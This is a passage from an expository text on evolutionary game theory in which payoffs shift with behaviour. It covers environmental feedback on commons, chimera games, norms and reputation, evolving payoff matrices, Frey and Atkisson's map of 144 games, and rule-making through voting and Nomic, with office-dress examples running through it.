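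$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,x(1-x)(1-2n)(1+x), \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = n(1-n)\,[\theta x - (1-x)].$$

The equation for $x$ is the replicator equation with a payoff gap that depends on the grass. In the equation for $n$, light grazers restore the grass $\theta$ times as fast as heavy grazers wear it down. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the herders change their habits much faster than the grass changes.

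Wang and colleagues set $\theta$ at 1.8, so the grass recovers whenever more than 36 per cent of herders graze lightly. If the grass is poor and few herders graze lightly at first, light grazing has the higher payoff and spreads, and the grass begins to recover once the share of light grazers passes 36 per cent. When $n$ passes one half, heavy grazing has the higher payoff and light grazing declines. Once the share of light grazers falls below 36 per cent, the grass deteriorates and the cycle starts again. As in the town where one group copied the other's fashions, each cycle returns exactly to where it began.

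The cycle closes exactly only because the two tables mirror each other. The general case is easier to describe with notation from *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020). A light grazer receives $R$ on meeting a light grazer and $S$ on meeting a heavy one. A heavy grazer receives $T$ on meeting a light grazer and $P$ on meeting a heavy one. Subscripts give the state of the grass.

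| | Gain from being the first to switch | Gain from switching when everyone else has |
|---|---|---|
| Lush grass, switching to heavy grazing (a "gold rush") | $T_1 - R_1$ | $P_1 - S_1$ |
| Bare grass, switching to light grazing (an "environmental movement") | $S_0 - P_0$ | $R_0 - T_0$ |

As Wang and Fu (2020) report in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, a village in Weitz and colleagues' model where all four gains are positive goes through ever wider swings if

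$$(P_1-S_1)(R_0-T_0) > (T_1-R_1)(S_0-P_0),$$

that is, if the two gains from following, multiplied together, exceed the two gains from leading. The village then passes closer and closer to the extremes of lush and bare grass, which is the "oscillating tragedy" of the title. If the inequality runs the other way, the swings shrink and the village settles on a mixture. In the example above both sides equal 2, so the swings neither grow nor shrink.

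A village can also get stuck with bare grass. According to Georgia Tech's press release *Game Theory Shows How Tragedies of the Commons Might be Averted*, the tragedy was avoidable only if cooperating on a depleted commons was worthwhile even while others went on degrading it. In the table, that means $S_0 - P_0$ has to be positive. Weitz concluded that "idealism matters", because a small group of cooperators can change conditions for everyone. But in the equations, the first light grazers don't need ideals, because they earn more and others imitate them for that reason.

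### Resources that recover by themselves

Without herders, the grass in that model would never change. Real pastures regrow, and real pollutants break down. Tilman and colleagues kept the weighted tables and gave the resource its own dynamics. For a pollutant that breaks down steadily, let $n$ measure how clean the water is and $x$ the share of people who pollute little. With suitable units, this gives

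$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(\pi_L - \pi_H), \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = \varepsilon(x - n),$$

where $\pi_L$ and $\pi_H$ are the average payoffs of polluting little and polluting heavily. The water drifts towards the level that present behaviour would sustain. A regrowing pasture or fish stock behaves in the same way apart from an extra positive factor. The long-run outcome depends mainly on the two gains from leading:

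| Does it pay to be first to overuse a rich resource? | Does it pay to be first to hold back from a poor one? | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Everyone holds back or the resource collapses, depending on the start |
| Yes | Yes | A stable mixture or endless cycles |
| No | Yes | Universal restraint is stable, though a mixture or cycles may also persist |
| Yes | No | Collapse is stable, though a mixture or cycles may also persist |

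When both answers are yes, cycles need the same inequality as before, and the resource must also respond slowly. Tilman and colleagues illustrate this with gains of 2 for leading the gold rush, 1 for following it, 1 for leading the environmental movement and 3 for following it. The payoff gap is then zero at a balance point of 58 per cent restraint, which is stable if $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.065. If the resource responds more slowly than that, the population never settles, because people are still rushing in after the resource has begun to fail.

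A plain fishery never cycles in this model. A boat's profit depends on how many fish there are, not on how many other boats fish hard, so being the first to change how hard it fishes is exactly as profitable as following others. Cycles appeared when Tilman and colleagues assumed that people get better at a fishing method as more of them use it, a bandwagon effect like that of office dress.

Weitz and colleagues found that how fast the resource changed did not affect whether cycles persisted. Tilman and colleagues explain the disagreement by showing that the earlier model is a limiting case, in which every part of the environment tips at the same level of use and nothing pulls the resource back towards a middle state. If different parts tip at different levels, speed matters. Wang and Fu describe a similar result for crowdsourcing projects whose organisers adjust the rewards for contributors,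 where cooperation became stable only if the rewards responded quickly enough.

Tilman and colleagues suggest that the resource $n$ could also stand for the quality of social norms, and they rework a model by Rand and colleagues in which some people think each decision through and others act from habit. Those who think decisions through build institutions that make life predictable. Habit then works almost as well without the effort, so fewer people think decisions through and the institutions deteriorate. This process can repeat in cycles.

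### Games that switch from one round to the next

In a *stochastic game*, the same players meet repeatedly, and their actions in one round affect which of several games they play in the next. Christian Hilbe and colleagues showed in 2018 that cooperation can evolve in this setting even if it would fail in each game on its own. A player who cheats today may face a game with lower payoffs tomorrow, which makes cheating less attractive even before anyone retaliates. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) describes this as feedback between behaviour and environment that can reinforce cooperation.

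In *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games* (Huang, Cao and Wang, 2020), simulated players learned from the rewards that followed their choices. Learning led to more cooperation than two rules that involved no learning when the temptation to cheat was weak, and to less when it was strong.

### When behaviour sets the payoffs directly

What people wear can directly affect what their clothes are worth to them, without first changing a resource such as grass or fish. In *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation*, Quetti, Civilini and colleagues (2025) removed the resource, so the share of cooperators, $\rho$, directly sets how the two payoff tables are mixed.

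They scale every table so that two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing. Two numbers then describe the game. $D_g$ is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and $D_r$ is what a player gains by defecting against a defector. The average advantage of cooperating is therefore

$$\Delta\pi = -\rho D_g - (1-\rho) D_r.$$

With fixed payoffs, the signs of the two numbers determine what happens:

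| $D_g$ | $D_r$ | Name of the game | Result if the payoffs stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Prisoner's Dilemma | Everyone defects |
| − | − | Harmony Game | Everyone cooperates |
| + | − | Snowdrift Game | A stable mixture |
| − | + | Stag Hunt | Everyone cooperates or everyone defects, depending on the start |

The rivals for promotion, who could dress plainly or expensively, were in a Prisoner's Dilemma. On this scale both their numbers are 1. An expensive suit gave its wearer an edge because it stood out, but if the whole office already dresses expensively, one more such suit impresses nobody. Suppose, then, that the rivals' dilemma holds only when everyone dresses plainly ($\rho = 1$). When everyone dresses expensively ($\rho = 0$), let $D_g$ be −1 and $D_r$ be −0.2, so that plain dress pays slightly more against an expensive dresser and much more against a plain one. In between,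 both numbers move in a straight line:

$$D_g = -1 + 2\rho, \qquad D_r = -0.2 + 1.2\rho.$$

Putting these into the formula gives the advantage of plain dress as

$$\Delta\pi = 0.2 - 0.4\rho - 0.8\rho^2,$$

which is zero when $\rho$ is about 0.31. At that point $D_g$ is −0.38 and $D_r$ is 0.17, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. If the payoffs stayed fixed at those values, the office could not remain there. The slightest excess of plain dressers would tip everyone into plain dress, and the slightest shortage would tip everyone into expensive dress. But because the payoffs move with the office, the balance holds:

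| Share dressing plainly | Game at that share | Advantage of plain dress | Advantage if the payoffs stayed as they are at 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Harmony Game | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| 20% | Stag Hunt | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| 31% | Stag Hunt | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | Stag Hunt | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| 60% | Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.33 | +0.16 |

Quetti and colleagues call such a case a *chimera game*. Someone who measured the payoffs in this office on a typical day would correctly identify a Stag Hunt but wrongly predict that the mixture could not last.

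Feedback can also make cooperation more rewarding as it spreads. If the game is the rivals' dilemma when nobody dresses plainly, and a Harmony Game with both numbers at −1 when everybody does, the advantage of plain dress is $2\rho - 1$. The office then ends up all plain or all expensive, depending on whether more or less than half of it dresses plainly at the start. Ordinary conventions behave this way too. Quetti and colleagues show that when the Harmony Game lies at the cooperative end, linear feedback never produces a stable mixture.

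The outcome also depends on the shape of the payoffs' response to behaviour. If the payoffs depend on $\rho^2$ instead of $\rho$, they hardly change until plain dress is common, and the balance in the chimera office rises from 31 to about 65 per cent. With other pairs of games, the same change means the population can end in either a lasting mixture or complete uniformity, depending on where it starts.

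### Reacting to old information

People often judge clothes by what others in the office wore some time ago, and Quetti and colleagues allow for such lags. At time $t$ people meet a population in which a share $\rho(t)$ cooperates, but their payoffs still depend on the share at the earlier time $t - \tau$.

The balance point stays at 31 per cent, since at rest the past and present shares are equal. What changes is how the office recovers from a disturbance. If $\eta$ is a small departure from the balance, then for the chimera office

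$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = 0.118\,\eta(t) - 0.309\,\eta(t-\tau).$$

The positive term comes from the Stag Hunt, in which any departure from the balance would grow if the payoffs stayed fixed. The negative term is the correction from the changing payoffs. It is stronger, so without a delay the office returns to the balance. With a delay, the correction responds to an earlier departure, which may already have reversed. Quetti and colleagues' formula puts the critical delay for this case at about 4.1 units of time, where one unit is the time in which an advantage of 1 would multiply the ratio of plain to expensive dressers by about 2.7. Any longer delay causes lasting cycles, which take about 22 units each when the delay is just above the critical value.

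As in Zajdela and Abrams's model of clothing, a single population can therefore produce fashion cycles without an elite that wants to escape its imitators. Here, cycles can arise simply because a look loses value as it spreads and people notice late. Quetti and colleagues suggest that slow markets, vaccination and the moderation of online platforms may work in the same way, but they don't fit the model to data from any of them.

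### Is it just one fixed game?

A sceptic can object that the game has not changed. The payoffs in the office always depend only on how many people dress plainly, so a single fixed game with a curved payoff function could describe them just as well.

Such a game is easy to construct. Suppose that people meet in threes, and that dressing plainly gains 0.2 if both of the others dress expensively, makes no difference if only one does, and loses 1 if neither does. These payoffs never change. The average advantage of plain dress is

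$$0.2(1-\rho)^2 - \rho^2 = 0.2 - 0.4\rho - 0.8\rho^2,$$

exactly as before. The balance at 31 per cent is no longer surprising, because in this game it pays to do what the others aren't doing. Quetti and colleagues say that cooperation between strangers on trading websites looks puzzling until one allows for the way reputations change the payoffs. The sceptic would answer that whoever found it puzzling had left reputation out of the payoffs.

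This is mathematically correct when the feedback has no delay. The two descriptions still differ about how the office works, and an intervention could separate them. Suppose the firm introduced a bonus scheme that fixed the payoffs between any two people at their values when 31 per cent dressed plainly. If Quetti and colleagues' description is right, the office would then settle on one style or the other. If people really are playing the game in threes, the scheme would have no shifting payoffs to fix, and the mixture would last.

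Delay gives another reply to the objection. With a long enough delay, the office's share passes through 31 per cent on the way up and again on the way down, with different payoffs each time. If payoffs were a fixed function of the present share, the share would always move in the same direction from a given point, so it could never cycle. The objection also fails for Weitz and colleagues' pasture, because the same number of light grazers can face lush grass or bare.

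The sceptic can still call the game fixed by including last year's clothes, or the state of the grass, in its description. A stochastic game is a larger fixed game of this kind, with rules for moving between its parts. This objection applies to every model, because every modeller has to write down how the payoffs change. But it has little force, since it doesn't deny that the players' own conduct changes what their choices are worth.

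A more serious limitation for the study of norms is that cooperation always means the same thing in Quetti and colleagues' model. They say that the changing payoffs may represent social norms, expectations or valuations, but the model contains no rule that anyone holds or could give up. Payoffs change in response to behaviour, not to changes in the content of a norm.

### A norm that rises and falls with the resource

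Mankat (2024), in *Norms as a Solution to the Tragedy of the Commons*, adds people's beliefs about right and wrong to the shared resource. Each person either exploits the resource ($a = 0$) or refrains ($a = 1$), and either holds the norm that exploiting it is wrong ($n = 1$) or doesn't ($n = 0$). The utility of refraining, compared with exploiting, is

$$u = a\,[\,np + s(\phi,\psi) - c(r)\,].$$

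Here $c(r)$ is the income lost by refraining, which grows with the stock $r$, and $p$ is the guilt that a believer avoids. The term $s(\phi,\psi)$ is the disapproval that anyone avoids by refraining, which is stronger when more people hold the norm ($\phi$) and when more people refrain ($\psi$). Depending on the parameter values, everyone exploits the resource, only the believers refrain, or everyone refrains.

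Mankat assumes that behaviour adjusts at once, while the stock and the norm change more slowly:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = r\,\delta(r) - e(1-\psi), \qquad \frac{d\phi}{dt} = v\phi(1-\phi)\,[(\sigma_1-\sigma_0)(\kappa s(\phi,\psi) - c(r)) + \gamma].$$

The stock grows by itself at the rate $\delta(r)$ and shrinks by the amount $e$ that people take. A share $\sigma_1$ of believers and a share $\sigma_0$ of unbelievers refrain. People copy the beliefs of successful people, and success combines income with social standing, which Mankat weights by $\kappa$. Guilt affects what believers do but doesn't count towards their success. Schools, media and laws add a steady push $\gamma$ in favour of the norm, and $v$ sets how fast beliefs change.

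When only believers refrain, the norm spreads if $\kappa s + \gamma$ exceeds $c(r)$. A growing stock makes this condition harder to meet, because exploiting a rich resource yields more. The population can settle with some people believing and refraining while the rest exploit a reduced stock. As the norm spreads, those who break it face more disapproval, which spreads it further. The balance is stable only if the stock corrects itself faster than the norm reinforces itself. Otherwise the population spirals away from the balance.

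The norm can also be in danger when disapproval alone is enough to stop everybody from exploiting even a full resource. Believers and unbelievers then behave identically and do equally well, so copying no longer favours the norm. Without some push from institutions, belief can drift downward unnoticed until disapproval is too weak to prevent exploitation, which then returns. Mankat finds that any push, however slight, prevents this.

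People who believe in a norm may still break it. Suppose everyone holds the norm, and refraining means giving up a payoff equal to the stock, which is between 0 and 1. Guilt lowers the payoff from exploiting the stock by 0.3, and disapproval lowers it by 0.6 if everyone refrains but only 0.2 if nobody does. While everyone refrains, the stock recovers until it exceeds 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Then everyone starts to exploit it, disapproval drops, and people don't stop until the stock falls below 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The stock therefore moves up and down between 0.5 and 0.9 while the whole population continues to think that exploiting it is wrong. Mankat proves that cycles of this kind are possible and suggests that they may explain why some shared resources neither recover fully nor disappear.

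Here the norm changes payoffs, payoffs change behaviour, and behaviour changes how many people hold the norm. The norm's content is fixed, so people can accept or drop the rule against exploiting the resource, but they can't replace it with a quota or a closed season.

### Norms for judging other people

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, allow norms with different content to compete. In *indirect reciprocity*, people help those with a good reputation and expect others to help them in turn. The norm in question decides who earns a good reputation. All four norms in the model approve of helping a person in good standing and disapprove of refusing. They differ in how they judge conduct towards someone in bad standing:

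| Norm | Helping a person in bad standing | Refusing to help a person in bad standing |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |
| Scoring | Good | Bad |

Players can always help, always refuse, or act as *discriminators*, who help only those in good standing. Receiving help is worth $b$. The state of the environment, $n$, changes what it costs to act. Helping costs $n$ and refusing costs $1-n$, so refusing is cheap in a rich environment and expensive in a poor one, as with heavy grazing. Let $f_S$ be the share of players who follow strategy $S$, $\nu_i$ the share who belong to the group with norm $i$, $f_c$ the frequency of helping, and $\pi$ the corresponding payoffs, with a bar for the average. The three parts then change together:

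$$\frac{df_S}{dt} = (1-w)f_S(\pi_S-\bar\pi), \quad \frac{d\nu_i}{dt} = w\,\nu_i(\pi_i-\bar\pi), \quad \frac{dn}{dt} = \eta n(1-n)[\theta f_c-(1-f_c)].$$

The weight $w$ sets how fast strategies change relative to norms, $\eta$ sets how quickly the environment responds to helping, and $\theta$ sets how strongly it responds.

With $w = 0$, only strategies and the environment change. In a population of discriminators and people who always refuse, with $b = 2$ and the 2 per cent error rates that Jiang and colleagues use, discriminators would win only from a starting share above 53 per cent if the environment stayed rich. At $n = 0.6$ they would need 11 per cent, and below $n = 0.5$ they could spread from a share near zero. So when refusers degrade the environment, they make it easier for discriminators to spread. By the time the environment recovers, discriminators can be common enough to persist.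 Jiang and colleagues find that discriminators take over across a wide range of conditions, though not when help is worth barely more than it costs. With $b = 1.01$, refusers can invade again once the environment has recovered, and the population may cycle.

With $w = 1$, everyone is a discriminator, and two groups with different norms compete for members. In a permanently poor environment, Scoring beats Shunning because Shunning cuts people off from too many useful partners. Once the environment responds to behaviour, Scoring loses this advantage, and either norm can win, depending on which has the better start. In the main simulations, Stern Judging displaces both from any starting point, and it is more likely than not to beat Simple Standing. But if helping restores the environment more strongly, Shunning can also resist Stern Judging.

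This model is the closest to the longer loop among those in which the environment responds to behaviour. The content of a norm affects reputations, reputations affect payoffs, and payoffs affect which norm spreads. But Jiang and colleagues concentrate on $w = 0$ and $w = 1$, where people never change strategies while norms are changing. With a value in between, players who always refuse could return while a new norm was still spreading, and a norm that wins among discriminators might lose in a mixed population. They leave that case to future work. Their players can also choose only from the four norms in the table.

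## Players who alter the payoffs of their own game

In the chimera office and on the pasture, people changed the payoffs as a by-product of what they did. People also change payoffs directly, as when a firm starts fining anyone who wears jeans to a client meeting. Some modellers therefore treat the payoff table as something that players carry, copy or choose.

### Escape and collapse

In *Evolutionary escape from the prisoner's dilemma* (2007), Worden and Levin modeled a population that began by playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, and occasionally introduced variations on the players' options. Successful variants spread and gradually changed the payoffs. The game reliably became one of *byproduct mutualism*, in which players help each other by doing what is best for themselves. Worden and Levin concluded that lasting Prisoner's Dilemmas may be rarer than theorists expect.

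Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, found nearly the opposite. In their model, 100 players play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, each with its own strategy and payoff table. A player gains $B$ when the other cooperates and loses $C$ when it cooperates itself. Players copy those who earn more, and mutations occasionally change a player's strategy or table. With the tables fixed at $B = 3$ and $C = 1$, cooperative strategies quickly took over. When the tables could also change, defection took over.

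Stewart and Plotkin assumed that a larger benefit always comes with a larger cost, according to the rule

$$B = 1.25\,C + 1.75.$$

While everyone cooperates, each player earns $B - C$, or $0.25C + 1.75$. A player whose table has a higher cost therefore earns slightly more, and others copy the table. But defecting against a cooperator saves the whole of $C$, so the gain from cheating grows four times as fast as the reward for cooperating. Their formulas also show which strategies can hold out against any newcomer:

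| Cost $C$ | Benefit $B$ | Each earns if both cooperate | Cooperative strategies that hold out | Defecting strategies that hold out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 71% | 13% |
| 2 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 51% | 19% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 26% | 27% |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 18% | 32% |

Players could earn more and more by cooperating, yet their average earnings often fell because they had stopped doing so.

### What comes with a better payoff

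The two results differ because of the trade-off between benefit and cost. *How selection acts on interactions, and why it favors mutual benefit* (Worden, 2008) describes simulations in which mutations change the entries of the payoff table directly. A mutation can then raise the reward for mutual cooperation without raising the reward for cheating. Among players who mostly cooperate, only an increase in the reward for mutual cooperation is worth much, so that reward can overtake the reward for cheating. Stewart and Plotkin's rule prevents this by raising both rewards at once.

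They checked this by changing the rule. When they held $C$ at 1 and let only $B$ grow, cooperation lasted. When each extra unit of cost brought only 0.75 units of benefit, players did better with payoff tables that had lower costs. A population that started with $B = 6$ and $C = 5$, mostly defecting, moved towards a cost of zero and a benefit of 2.25, and cooperation took over. Worden likewise notes that selection always pulls towards mutual benefit, but that a population may not get there if it lacks suitable variation. The models differ in which changes they treat as possible.

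Both kinds of change could happen to the promotion rivals. Suppose the promotion is worth 4, an expensive suit costs 1, and the better-dressed rival wins, with even odds if they dress alike. This gives the payoffs in the original example, where each rival gets 2 if both dress plainly and a rival who dresses up alone gets 3. If the firm raises the value of the promotion to 6, each gets 3 if both dress plainly, but a rival who dresses up alone gets 5, so the gain from dressing up alone doubles from 1 to 2. If the managers instead stop noticing suits, plain dress becomes the better choice without any other change.

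Stewart and Plotkin also let exploited cooperators recover a share $\alpha$ of the benefit they had missed. Cooperation still collapsed, but then $\alpha$ rose to its maximum of 1, which turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Snowdrift Game. Players then took turns cooperating, which earns them an average of $B - C/2$, more than the $B - C$ they would earn by always cooperating. So this population did leave the dilemma, but for a different game from the one Worden and Levin's players reached.

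A trade-off can also help cooperation. Király, Varga and Garay (2026), in *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game*, imagine two predators attacking the same herd. Each either stalks, which is cheap, or chases, which costs more but helps the other to make a kill. Larger predators eat more and pay more for every hunt, but the prey they can catch grows faster than their appetite. In their numerical example, the payoffs to one predator are these:

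| Predator size | Stalk, other stalks | Chase, other stalks | Stalk, other chases | Chase, other chases | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.03 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.04 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.37 | Hawk–dove (Snowdrift) |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.66 | Harmony Game |

Above size 1, a predator that fails can eat what the other leaves, so it loses less from a failed chase. Growth benefits any predator that starts above a size of about 0.58, and the dilemma disappears as it grows. Smaller predators shrink. Király and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration, and the last step depends on an exact tie (0.66 against 0.66). If a stalker beside a chaser succeeded 43 per cent of the time instead of 42.5, the game would remain hawk–dove forever, but behaviour would hardly differ, because fewer than 2 per cent of hunts would be stalks.

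### Paying the other player to cooperate

Players can also change each other's payoffs. Akçay and Roughgarden (2011), in *The Evolution of Payoff Matrices*, found that mutants who give their partners an incentive to cooperate can invade a population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. The resulting game resembles hawk–dove.

The promotion rivals show why such generosity can pay. Call them Ann and Ben, and suppose Ann makes a binding promise to give Ben 1.2 if he dresses plainly. Ben now does better in plain clothes whatever Ann wears, and Ann does better by dressing up:

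| Who promises 1.2 | What they wear | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Both expensive | 1 | 1 |
| Ann only | Ann expensive, Ben plain | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Both | Both plain | 2 | 2 |

Ann and Ben each gain by promising, whether or not the other does. But the promise has to be binding, because once Ben has dressed plainly, Ann would rather keep the money.

In this example Ann pays for the incentive herself. *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoners Dilemma with Paid Incentives* (2022) criticises an earlier design for learning agents, which also left out a trade-off because rewarding another agent cost nothing. Those agents could raise the rewards they gave until mutual cooperation became an equilibrium, but only by creating value from nothing.

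### A map of 144 games

In all these models, better payoff tables spread because people copy them or offspring inherit them. In Frey and Atkisson's *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes* (2020), one player instead chooses the next game.

Frey and Atkisson's games have two players with two actions each, giving four outcomes. Each player ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) without ties, so the two rankings can combine in 24 × 24 = 576 ways. They count games as the same if they differ only in the names of one or both players' actions, which divides the total by four and leaves 144 games. Two games are *neighbours* if they differ by one swap of adjacent ranks (1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4) in one player's ranking, so every game has six neighbours.

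The two players start with a random game, and whoever does better in it controls every later move. The controller wants a game whose only Nash equilibrium is one where neither player randomises and the controller gets a payoff of 4. The controller doesn't care what the other player gets.

A game is *win-win* if the same outcome is best for both players. Of the 144 games, 36 (25 per cent) are win-win, as are 27 (50 per cent) of the 54 games that would satisfy a self-interested controller. In a 2019 preprint of the same title, Frey and Atkisson also tried controllers who break ties between games by their lead over the other player or by the pair's total payoff. None of the end points were win-win for the first kind of controller, and all of them were for the second. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, since a win-win outcome gives neither player a lead and has the highest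 possible total.

A short count explains the 50 per cent figure. The controller's favourite outcome can last only if the other player prefers it to the one outcome they could reach by switching alone. A randomly chosen outcome has a one in four chance of being the other player's favourite. If they must also prefer it to one particular alternative, the chance rises to one in two. Selfish controllers end up with fairer games because they need the other player not to switch.

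With more players, many more outcomes compete to be each player's favourite. The same count for $n$ players gives a win-win share of $2^{-n(n-1)}$ among all games and $2^{-(n-1)^2}$ among the end points:

| Players | Win-win among all games | Win-win among end points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 16 |
| 4 | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 512 |
| 6 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 34 million |

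The count shows that win-win games become rare more slowly among the end points than among all games, although Frey and Atkisson write the opposite. The difference matters little in practice, because both shares soon become tiny. The gap between the two groups in their broader measure, the inequality of payoffs in equilibrium, also shrinks quickly to almost nothing.

### Three swaps out of the dilemma

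Frey and Atkisson illustrate a journey through these games with a path from the Prisoner's Dilemma to a win-win game. The promotion rivals can make such a journey in three swaps. Ann's rank comes first in each pair:

| Game | Both plain | Ann plain, Ben expensive | Ann expensive, Ben plain | Both expensive | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | Both expensive |
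| After swapping Ann's 3 and 4 | 4, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | Both expensive |
| After swapping Ben's 3 and 4 (Stag Hunt) | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | Both plain, or both expensive |
| After swapping Ann's 1 and 2 | 4, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | Both plain |

After the first swap, Ann would rather they both compete in plain clothes than win by outdressing Ben. Both still dress expensively, because Ben does better in expensive clothes whatever Ann wears, and Ann's best reply is to match him. After the second swap, Ben also prefers that they both dress plainly over outdressing Ann. Plain dress can then last if they reach it, but so can expensive dress. After the third swap, Ann would rather be outdressed than have both of them dress expensively. Plain dress is then her better choice whatever Ben does, and his best reply is to dress plainly too.

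A self-interested controller would not take this path. Under Frey and Atkisson's rule, the changes end when no neighbouring game is strongly preferred to the current one. The first swap still leaves Ann with a 2, and the second removes the single equilibrium she wants. She can get a 4 immediately by moving from the Prisoner's Dilemma to a different neighbour, in which Ben's 1 and 2 are swapped and he would rather be outdressed than match her. Ann then dresses up, Ben does not and gets a 2, and she has no reason to change the game again.

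Swaps that bring the controller no gain matter elsewhere on the map too. Of the 90 games that would not satisfy a self-interested controller, 21 have no neighbour that would. One of them is the office where everyone would be better off in style A but people in style B sneer at anyone in style A. No single swap leaves that office with only one equilibrium. A controller who moves only for a gain would stop there, but one willing to make a swap without gain could get out in two swaps. The preprint's figure of zero also depends on some swaps without gain, because in some win-win games no single swap would put the controller ahead. The percentages therefore describe the games that would satisfy a controller, but a controller who moves only for a gain may not reach one of them.

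### Who gets to change the game

To make cooperation difficult, Frey and Atkisson gave all the power to the first winner. They compare the result to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. They mention that a random player or a majority could choose instead, but did not test this.

The controller's power is greater than it looks, because it includes changing the other player's payoffs. If Ann could change only her own ranking, no single swap would give her a 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but two would. She could swap her 2 and 3, and then her 3 and 4, after which she would most prefer that both of them dress expensively. They would dress as they did before, and only her preferences would have changed. We can't tell this change from a real improvement by ranks alone, because every player always has some outcome ranked 4.

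Stewart and Plotkin's results also depend on whose payoffs a player can change. In their main model, a mutation changes the payoffs of the player who carries it. If players instead set their opponents' costs, a player can raise its own benefit while others bear the cost, and cooperation still collapses. If players set their opponents' benefits, a player who gives more bears the cost and gains nothing directly. Costs then fall and cooperation spreads, but cooperators earn less from each other than before. With the starting values above, they would each earn at most 1.75 if the cost fell to zero, compared with 2 at the start.

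In *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments* (2023), by Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues, selection acts on games and strategies together, and nobody controls the game. Cooperative games tended to win out when enough players cooperated at the start. On a grid where players met only their neighbours, it also helped if similar games were clustered.

### A table without labels

Frey and Atkisson propose their model as an account of norms. They argue that a norm changes the consequences of people's actions as well as their behavior, so people who live under it are playing a different game. Bicchieri's model has the same implication, since a norm there turns a dilemma into a coordination game. But a change in payoffs is not necessarily a change in a norm.

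The map also can't show which behaviour a norm forbids. In the office example, a norm against casual dress and an equally strong norm against formal dress pushed people in opposite directions, but their tables have the same ranks without the names of the styles: 4 if both people wear the approved style, 3 if both wear the other, 2 for wearing the approved style alone and 1 for wearing the other alone. An office that switched from requiring suits to forbidding them would therefore stay at the same point on the map.

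Returning to the 576 labelled tables would distinguish those two offices, but a tax on jeans could still produce the same table as disapproval of jeans. Swaps also can't add a third style, because every game on the map has exactly two actions for each player. A model of changes in norm content must include the norm itself as well as the payoffs that follow from it. Bicchieri's function for norm content is one way to represent the norm, but the players in her model can't change it.

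## Groups that choose their rules by vote, migration or bargaining

The staff of an office can vote to change their dress code. *Playing the political game* (Powers, Perret and Currie, 2023) describes such rule-making as two linked games. In the *political game*, people argue over rules and settle on some. In the *economic game*, they act under those rules, and the outcome determines what they earn or eat. Players in the political game are therefore choosing between payoff tables for the economic game, and a player who thinks ahead will consider how everyone would behave under each one.

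### Three levels of rules

Elinor Ostrom's definition of an institution, quoted in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, includes both the rules of a game, such as what people may do and what payoffs follow, and the rules for choosing them, such as who may decide and how to combine their votes. In her hierarchy, *operational* rules govern everyday conduct, *collective-choice* rules determine who may change the operational rules and how, and *constitutional* rules determine who may change the collective-choice rules.

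Take a firm with ten partners and twenty associates. Its operational rule is that everyone wears a suit. Eight partners and six associates want to keep the rule, while two partners and fourteen associates want to allow jeans. What the firm wears then depends on its collective-choice rule:

| Who votes | Votes needed to allow jeans | Votes for jeans | Dress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners, by majority | 6 of 10 | 2 | Suits |
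| All staff, by majority | 16 of 30 | 16 | Jeans |
| All staff, by two-thirds | 20 of 30 | 16 | Suits |

Everyone has the same tastes in all three rows. Suppose the partnership agreement, the firm's constitution, lets only the partners decide who votes. The eight who like suits can foresee that a majority vote of all staff would bring in jeans, so their preference for suits gives them a reason to keep the vote to themselves. They might still give way if associates kept leaving for firms that allow jeans.

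### A game whose moves change its rules

The partners can also amend the partnership agreement, under whatever rule governs amendments, and they might want to amend that rule too. The philosopher Peter Suber invented the game Nomic to explore this kind of self-amendment. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) quotes his description of Nomic as "a game in which changing the rules is a move". On each turn a player proposes a change and everyone votes on it. At first a change needs a unanimous vote, but players can also propose to change the voting rule.

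People may accept a rule that will hurt some of them if they don't know who will be hurt. Suppose five players have a prize of 100 to share, and the rules can divide it in any way. While every change needs all five votes, an equal split of 20 each is a likely outcome. If they switch to majority voting, any three can award themselves 33 each and leave the other two with nothing. A player who doesn't know which three will combine has a three in five chance of being among them. That is worth 20 on average, so the player has no strong reason to oppose the switch. A player who suspects that the other four are friends should vote against it, and one vote is enough to block it.

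In Suber's game Nomic, the rules for changing rules also apply to themselves, so the game doesn't need an endless series of higher rules. This doesn't explain why players obey the rules. Rule 101 requires them to, but a player who ignores the other rules can ignore that one too. The game works because the people who play it want to keep playing.

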